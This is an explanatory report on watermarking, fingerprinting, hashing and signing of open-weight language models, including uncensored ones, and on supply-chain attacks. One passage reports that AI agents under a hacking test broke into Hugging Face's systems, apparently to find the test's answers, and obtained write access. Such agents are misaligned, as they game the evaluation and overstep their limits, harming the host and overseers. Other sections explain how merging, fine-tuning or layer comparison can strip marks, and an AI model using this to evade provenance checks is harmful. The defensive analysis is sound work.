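*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a signature for tracing stolen models. The owner picks weights at random in one matrix and shifts each slightly, in a pattern only the owner knows. The calculation takes 0.1 seconds on one GPU, and the experiments suggest the owner could still read the signature after a thief fine-tuned the model. The owner needs the weights file to read the signature, so it doesn't help with a hosted model.

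An owner can instead train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a scheme with eight secret questions, in which a single agreed answer counts as proof. The owner can check for the mark through a chat window, but *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists fine-tuning, merging and filtering among the things that can weaken it. Such a mark is a backdoor with a harmless response, so someone who finds an unexplained trigger in an anonymous model can't assume that it's part of an attack.

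### The green-list test

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The watermark changes the scores just before that choice:

1. A secret key and the preceding text determine a random-looking "green list", which might contain a quarter of the vocabulary. The next position in the text normally gets a different list.
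2. The software adds a fixed boost to the score of every green token. A boost of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against any other token by about 7.4.
3. The software picks a token as usual. The text still reads normally, but it has more green tokens than chance would produce.

Anyone with the key can work out the green list at each position and count the green tokens. The test is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

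where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number from the green lists, and g is the share expected by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

In an unmarked text of 200 tokens with g = 0.25, about 50 tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If a text of that length has 80 green tokens, z is 30 divided by 6.1, or about 4.9. The text would count as marked under the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use as an example, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts.

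The usual conversion of z into a probability suggests that about one in 2 million unmarked texts would have 80 or more green tokens. That conversion is only an approximation, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses the binomial distribution for the count, which here gives about one in 450,000. The difference hardly matters for a single text, but someone who scanned a million unmarked posts should expect about two false matches at this threshold.

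Short texts are harder to identify. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the share is still 40%, but z is only 2.4. Predictable text is also harder to identify, because boosting green tokens rarely changes the choice when one token is almost certain to come next.

### Moving the mark into the weights

A company that hosts its own model can apply the boost on its servers, where customers can't turn it off. When people download the weights, their own software picks the tokens and leaves out the boost. The resulting text has no watermark because the boost was never part of the weights file.

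Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark in the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods. One is to train a copy of the model to imitate the original with the boost switched on, until the copy favours green tokens without the software. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that the copy learns the green lists imperfectly, which lowered the detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.84 in one test. Their method, OpenMark, adjusts the watermark's preferences during training to make them easier for the model to learn.

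Other methods edit the weights directly. An early one added random numbers to the token scores through an output bias, a component most open-weight models don't have, so anyone who inspects the file can find and delete it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead alters the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal activity into token scores. The altered layer selects among several green lists according to the meaning of the text so far, so a reworded sentence should still get a similar list. After another model had paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still caught 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, with 1% false alarms.

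The OpenStamp detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original. The developer has to keep the original output layer secret, because anyone who had both layers could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say that the method doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public.

Makers of uncensored models usually start from a public release, so a reader could find an OpenStamp mark in an abliterated Llama by comparing its output layer with Meta's, then restore Meta's version. Young's edits did not change the output layer, so a change there would be suspicious. A mark added by training would be much harder to find in a model uncensored by fine-tuning, because the two sets of changes would be mixed together.

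### What survives later changes

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama-2-7B in several ways, altered the model, and measured how many 200-token texts the detector still caught at a 5% false-positive rate. Quantisation made little difference. At 4 bits, the detector caught the trained green-list watermark in 98–99% of texts, compared with 99% before quantisation. OpenStamp also survived 4-bit quantisation in Bakshi and colleagues' tests. Converting a model to GGUF therefore probably won't remove a text watermark.

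Merging weakens the watermark much more. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged the marked model equally with the unmarked original, detection fell to 50%. With nine parts original to one part marked, detection was 4%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) describe a partial solution in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. At every training step, they temporarily blend the model with its unwatermarked base and train the blend to write watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary training, and by up to 51. But fine-tuning on German or mathematics still reduced detection in that subject from about 98% to 15–25%.

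Fine-tuning is a problem for every method. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The mark lasted longer than two older ones, which were detected in only 17–39% of texts after the same fine-tuning. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) retested OpenStamp on 64-token texts.

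| Mark | Tested by | False-alarm limit | Fine-tuning | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained green list | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 500 steps, all weights | 35% |
| OpenMark | Xue and colleagues | 5% | 300 steps, then 1,500 | 70%, then 37% |
| OpenStamp | Shekhar and colleagues | 1% | 500 steps, small adapter | 28.8% and 11.6% on two models |
| WoE | *WoE Wrote It?* | 1% | 1,000 steps | 60.4% and 65.5% on two models |

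The models, training and text lengths differ, so the table doesn't show which mark is best. A text the detector misses may still contain a weak signal. In Shekhar and colleagues' tests, the detector's AUC was still 0.975 and 0.930 after fine-tuning, so a lower threshold would have caught more texts but also raised more false alarms.

### Abliteration and the mark

None of these studies lists an abliterated model among those it tested. Shekhar and colleagues examined why a watermark fades, which gives some idea of what to expect from abliteration. They froze the output layer during fine-tuning, so the OpenStamp edit never changed. Detection fell anyway, because the rest of the model had learned to prefer different tokens.

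For a small change to the model, they show that

change in average evidence per token ≈ Cov(d, r)

where d is the boost that the watermark gives each token and r is the change in each token's score after the modification. The covariance is negative if the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the watermark raises. In Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning reduced the evidence by 0.211 per token, close to the predicted 0.216. Over 64 tokens this adds up to about 13.5, while the detector needs a total of only 4.6 to flag a text. Pruning also changed the scores a lot, but mostly in ways unrelated to the watermark, and detection fell only from 94.8% to 90.8%.

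A text watermark in an official release would probably survive abliteration, but this needs testing. Abliteration has no obvious tendency to counteract a watermark's biases, and it usually changes ordinary answers much less than fine-tuning does. Uncensoring by fine-tuning is more likely to weaken the watermark, particularly in chat answers. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the OpenStamp watermark was still detectable in every news-style text but in only 70% of answers to instructions.

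These marks don't last well, but that doesn't protect someone who downloads an unknown model. Whoever uncensored the model could add a mark after all the fine-tuning and merging, so it would only have to survive quantisation, which it usually does.

### What a mark can reveal about a user

The uploader has to find text the model wrote and test it for the watermark, because a watermark doesn't send anything over the internet. Text that stays on the user's computer therefore remains private. If a user posts the text in public, about 150 words may be enough to detect the watermark.

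Suppose 1,500 people use an uncensored model that watermarks its text, and one of them anonymously publishes a political essay written with it. The uploader can test the essay and conclude that it probably came from this model, but can't tell from the watermark which user wrote it, because everyone has the same file. Still, if two accounts on a small forum both post watermarked text, one person may well be behind both.

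The uploader could identify someone by the mark alone only by giving each person a different copy. Gloaguen and colleagues note that developers generally release a single fixed model. A private seller could put a different key in each copy, but would then have to test a suspicious text against every key. With 1,000 keys and a threshold of 4, an unmarked text would have about a 3% chance of matching at least one. Users can confirm that their copy is not unique by checking that its hash matches other people's.

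Other records, such as the contact details that Young collects for his gated models, can also connect a shared mark to a person. If only five people have downloaded a gated model, those five are the first suspects for any text that carries its mark. The author may be someone else, though, because any of the five could have passed the file on.

A watermark could also reveal what a conversation was about. *The Shape of Ownership* mentions a watermark confined to mathematics, and an uploader could presumably choose a more sensitive subject. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) describes altered image-generating models that hide a message in a picture only when a trigger is present. The detector's AUC was 0.985, and the message survived common image processing. Because these experiments used images, they are only indirect evidence about text.

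Users can't reliably check a model's text for a watermark without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a method that prompts the model to choose a word after many different sentences. With a green-list watermark, the last few words shift the choice in the same way, whatever came before them. But some natural word preferences produce the same pattern, so the test can't distinguish them from a watermark. Someone who knows which base model was used could run the test on both models and look for a difference.

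For most people who use an anonymously uploaded model at home, malware is a more serious risk than a watermark. A watermark matters more to a dissident or whistleblower who uses the model to disguise their writing style before publishing. An anonymous upload is a poor choice for that purpose, even if its files are free of malware.

### Legitimate uses and false matches

The same techniques help a developer prove that a competitor has copied a model, or find out which customer leaked one. A text mark could also help a website label generated text. Text marks would be especially useful in open-weight models, because without them people can avoid a hosted service's marks by running a model themselves.

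A publisher can disclose that a model has a text watermark without revealing the key. Users could then decide whether to publish text written with the model, although the disclosure would also warn anyone who wants to remove the watermark. If an anonymous upload has an undisclosed watermark, users can't make that choice, and they can't tell whether the uploader added it to trace leaks or to monitor users.

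A match also doesn't prove that the watermarked model produced the text, because another model can learn a green-list preference by training on marked text, and its output might then match the key. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that OpenStamp's typical score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so no single false-alarm rate applies to every source. Such a score alone doesn't justify accusing a person of writing something.

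### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, the account miqudev published a model, Miqu-1-70B, on Hugging Face. It was a leaked model, not one altered to remove its refusals. The Decoder reports that an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan the same day, and that early testers found the model at least as good as Mistral AI's best open-weight model.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, soon confirmed the leak on X. In the statement, quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and called the leaked version "quantised (and watermarked)". He said Mistral AI had based the model on Meta's Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues later found the same with a lineage test.

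Mensch's Hugging Face account also opened a discussion, *Might consider attribution*, on the leaked model's page. One user asked there whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral AI had given its partners a version that was already quantised. If so, the watermark should have been in the files the leaker received.

The quoted statement leaves unclear whether the watermark identified the file or appeared in the model's text, and whether it led Mistral AI to the leaker. Outsiders couldn't test for the watermark without the company's method. A different mark in each customer's copy could have led Mistral AI to the leaker, but the company might have found out another way.

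Someone who downloaded Miqu before Mensch's statement had no model card disclosing a watermark. If the watermark appeared in Miqu's output and was unique to one customer, any text strangers generated with it would have seemed to come from that customer's copy.

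## Hashes, signatures and rebuilding a model from its record

Most users can't search a model's weights for backdoors or watermarks themselves. They can rely on someone else's examination only if they have the same file that person examined, which they can check by comparing hashes. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into one of about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Nobody has found two different files with the same value, so files with matching hashes are identical for all practical purposes.

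A matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe or who made it. Cornelißen, for example, used one to recognise a malicious timdedid model on Ollama. A hash from the download page is only as reliable as whoever controls that page.

### Pinned revisions and reused account names

A Hugging Face repository uses Git, a system for tracking versions of code. Git identifies each saved version by a commit hash, which it computes from the contents and the history. Weights are too large for Git to store directly, so the repository holds a small pointer file containing their SHA-256 hash.

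A program that requests a model by name alone gets the newest version. If it pins a revision by giving a commit hash, it gets the same files every time, or an error if they are gone. Pinning would have protected someone who chose a harmless version of a model before an attacker changed its template.

Without a pinned revision, files can change even during a download. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models. The library fetched a model in two requests but checked for untrusted code only after the first. An attacker could exploit one of the flaws by changing the repository between the two requests. Pinning a revision should prevent this, because both requests would then fetch the same version. It wouldn't help with the other two flaws,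 in which the malicious code could already be in the repository. Hugging Face fixed all three in version 0.38.0.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name again and upload a different model under the old address. Every program that requests the model by name will then fetch the new one.

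The substitution is harder to notice if the original owner first moved the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same model name, the redirect stops and the programs fetch the stranger's model without interruption.

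Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Both services deployed the model, which gave the researchers access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist, but in September 2025 the researchers still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

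Applications that use uncensored models could be exposed in the same way, since the model makers' accounts sometimes disappear, as Triangle104's did. It is unclear whether a stranger could register that name, because Saraf and Balassiano studied accounts that their owners had deleted, and someone other than the owner may have removed Triangle104's. A pinned revision protects the user either way, because the stranger's repository wouldn't contain the old commit and the download would fail.

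### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Users who pin a revision still have to trust the host. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Users wanted to know whether the agents had altered any models on the site.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications hosted on the site). The company was firmer about its own software packages and container images, which it said were "verified clean". It was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer data.

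According to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

These statements cover what the agents changed, not what they could have changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the agents reached a small set of source-control repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped in its software, and nothing in the company's account is evidence that someone altered a hosted model.

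An outsider can check a particular model for tampering only with a record from before the breach. According to Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. If a user saved a file's hash in June and today's download matches it, the file hasn't changed since then. Users without such a record have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### How model signing works

Signatures let users detect a change to a file without having saved its hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder who replaces the file on the host can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the private key.

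A model consists of many files, and a separate signature for each would be tedious to check. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a list of all the files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the signature file is built up in layers:

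1. The signer's software computes a hash for each file and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard form that ties a claim to particular hashes.
3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a digital envelope.
4. It adds whatever a user needs for checking, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a small file beside the model. The model's own files don't change.
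5. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from a company or a free service called Sigstore, which removes the need to look after a key for years. The signer logs in to an existing account, for example with an email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a temporary key. The software signs the model, enters the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key. A user later checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the signer used it while it was valid. Because the log is public, the owner of an account can also discover signatures they didn't make.

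*Signing ML Artifacts*, published in September 2025 by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends that makers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends that users check the signature after downloading and again just before loading, and that anyone who fine-tunes or quantises a model sign the result as a new model.

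Signing protects users from a model altered by a malicious or compromised host only if they check the signature and learn which key or account to expect from somewhere the host doesn't control. Otherwise, the host could replace the model, the signature and the stated key together. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" this risk is therefore too strong.

CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signer can add a test score to the signed record, but the signature proves only that the signer claimed that score. An attacker can also sign a trojan, so users still need to scan signed files.

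### A lasting key for a pseudonymous maker

A maker who wants to stay anonymous can create one key pair, publish the public key in several places and sign every release with the private key. The signatures link each release to the earlier ones. If outsiders have rebuilt four of the maker's twelve models and found no discrepancies, a user who finds a thirteenth signed with the same key knows that it comes from the same key holder as those four, even though nobody knows that person's name.

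The maker's signing key is more useful than an account name because it doesn't depend on the host. A stranger who takes over the account, or registers its name after it is deleted, can't sign with the old key. If Hugging Face removes the maker's models, the maker can publish them elsewhere and users can still recognise the signature. An unsigned model under the maker's name becomes suspicious, but only if the maker has signed every previous release.

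Sigstore is a less natural choice for a maker who wants to stay anonymous, because the certificate includes the account they logged in with and goes into a public log. They could create an account that doesn't reveal their name, or sign with an ordinary key instead. The model-signing software supports ordinary keys and keys stored in separate hardware devices (*model-signing 1.1.1*, current package page).

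Anyone who steals or buys an ordinary key can make signatures that look exactly like the maker's. If the maker loses the key, they can't continue the history unless they had already signed a replacement. A signature also doesn't reliably show when it was made, so a newcomer could sign a dozen models in one afternoon and backdate them across three years. Users need outside evidence of the dates, such as entries in a public log or hashes that other people recorded at the time.

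A long history also doesn't protect users from a patient attacker. The publisher in the SilentCall study would release a good model and wait for users to trust it, and keeping the same signing key would help build that trust.

### Who signs models

With Granite 4.0, IBM began signing every version of its Granite models that it released on Hugging Face, according to the company's announcement. IBM publishes the instructions for checking the signatures on its own website, where an intruder on Hugging Face couldn't change them. But IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* calls model signing "an experimental feature" that may change in ways that break existing checks.

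IBM switched to certificates from DigiCert with Granite 5.0. For versions up to 4.2, it had used a Sigstore certificate with a company email address. A user whose software accepted only that email address would have to add the new certificates and check that the instructions for doing so came from IBM.

Nvidia's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the OMS format, according to HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification. Nvidia displays a badge on the catalogue pages of signed models. Kaggle has tried automatic signing. OpenSSF describes a prototype in which makers upload a model as usual and the system signs it in the background. This would spare makers the extra work, but a signature made during the upload can't reveal changes made to the model before then.

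Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first stable version of the signing software, which its developers designed so that sites such as Hugging Face could build it in. OpenSSF and HiddenLayer give NGC and Kaggle as examples of adoption, but not Hugging Face. Uploaders to Hugging Face can sign their changes to a repository with their own key, or include an OMS signature as an extra file, as IBM does.

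There doesn't seem to be a recent count of how many makers do either. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three other services, but it came out before OMS existed. For uncensored models, what repackagers do matters most, and it is unclear whether the three largest sign their copies.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signature on the finished files doesn't show how they were made. Software companies document this in a build record, which lists the inputs, the settings, the system that ran the build and the hash of the result. The best-known framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

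SLSA's build levels depend on who produces the record. At level 1 a record exists, but the maker may have written it. Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record, and at level 3 the service also keeps its signing key where the build can't access it. Someone who abliterates a model on their own computer can therefore reach only level 1, and users have to trust that person's account of what they ran. At the higher levels, users rely on the service instead, which suits a pseudonymous maker who has no reputation yet.

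An AI bill of materials is a list of ingredients. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes it as a machine-readable record of models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset could search its lists for every model trained on it, which is much harder with model cards written as ordinary text. The search would miss any ingredient that the maker left off the list.

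The developer ralphbean notes in a GitHub discussion that a model signature, a build record and a bill of materials can share a format, as in-toto statements about the same model. He asks whether the model signature should also include the hashes of the other records. If it did, nobody could remove the bill of materials unnoticed, but the maker would have to sign again whenever someone added a record, such as the result of an independent rebuild.

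### From a signed base to a signed GGUF

Suppose a pseudonymous maker abliterates a signed Granite model and three other people handle the result. In the table, A, B and C are the hashes of the base model, the altered model and the GGUF. If a model has several files, its letter stands for a root hash, a single value computed from the whole manifest.

| Step | Who signs | What the signed record states |
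|---|---|---|
| Base model | IBM | These files have hash A |
| Alteration | The maker | This tool, with these settings, turned A into B |
| Rebuild | An independent tester | I repeated the alteration on A and also got B |
| Quantised copy | The repackager | This converter, with these settings, turned B into C |

A user who downloads the GGUF computes its hash, C, finds it in the repackager's record and follows the hashes back through B to A. Casper and colleagues point out that repeated modification and redistribution make it hard to determine who is accountable for harm, but here each person has signed for one step. If the GGUF misbehaves and the altered model doesn't, the conversion is the likely cause.

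Someone can check the conversion by repeating it, since the same converter version and settings should usually produce the same file. Some methods decide how to round using measurements of the model taken on sample text, so the record also has to include the hash of those measurements.

The alteration is harder to repeat exactly because computers round as they add. A computer that keeps four significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 0.4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines the results can vary between machines and sometimes between runs. If this changes one weight out of 8 billion by the smallest possible amount, the tester gets a completely different hash from B.

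An unrecorded tool version has the same effect. Even careful instructions can be ambiguous about the version. IBM's page tells users of older Granite models to install version 1.0.1 of the signing software, but the command below that instruction installs version 1.1.1. The difference probably doesn't matter for checking a signature, but a small change in an abliteration tool could affect every edited matrix. A tester who doesn't know the version can try several. If one of them produces B, the question is settled, because an accidental match is practically impossible. If none does, the tester can't tell whether the maker used another version or altered the files afterwards.

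Signatures and records can also miss a change to the chat template. In a safetensors repository the template is often a separate file. If the signer leaves it out of the manifest, anyone who controls the repository can change it without invalidating the signature. A GGUF contains its template, so a signature on the whole file covers it. But the repackager may have replaced the maker's template, and a record that describes only the conversion of the weights would still be true. The user has to compare the template with the one in the maker's signed files. A publisher who is the attacker, as Mir2k was, can sign the poisoned version.

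### When close is good enough

If the hashes differ, the tester can still compare the numbers. One useful measure for each edited matrix is

e = ‖W(rebuilt) − W(published)‖ / ‖W(published) − W(base)‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a difference. The numerator is how far the rebuild is from the published model, and the denominator is how far the maker's edit moved the matrix. If the edit has size 8 and the rebuild differs from the published model by 0.04, e is 0.5%, and the recorded method accounts for nearly all of the change. If e is close to 100%, the rebuild is about as far from the published model as the untouched base is, so the recorded method doesn't account for the edit.

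A small e can be accepted in place of an exact match if the remaining differences look like rounding. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. If two people honestly apply the same simple edit, most of the weights should be identical and most of the others should differ by one step, with no pattern in the differences. Matrices that the maker says they didn't edit should still match exactly, because nothing in them was recalculated.

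This comparison is much less useful for fine-tuning. Small rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps, and a different random seed can produce quite different weights from the same data. Testers may then only be able to compare behaviour, as Young did when he counted refusals in his recreated models. Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in other ways.

Even a strict numerical test can miss small hidden changes. Moving selected weights by one step each could be enough to embed a watermark like those used to identify stolen models, and the result might look like ordinary rounding. A tester worried about this can use their own rebuild instead of the published file. Everyone else depends on the tester, which is a reason to want several signed rebuilds by people who don't know each other.

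A rebuild repeats any flaws in the recorded base model and training data. If the base model had a backdoor, or the maker fine-tuned it on a poisoned dataset, a tester who follows the record will probably produce a model with the same backdoor, and its hashes may match the original's.
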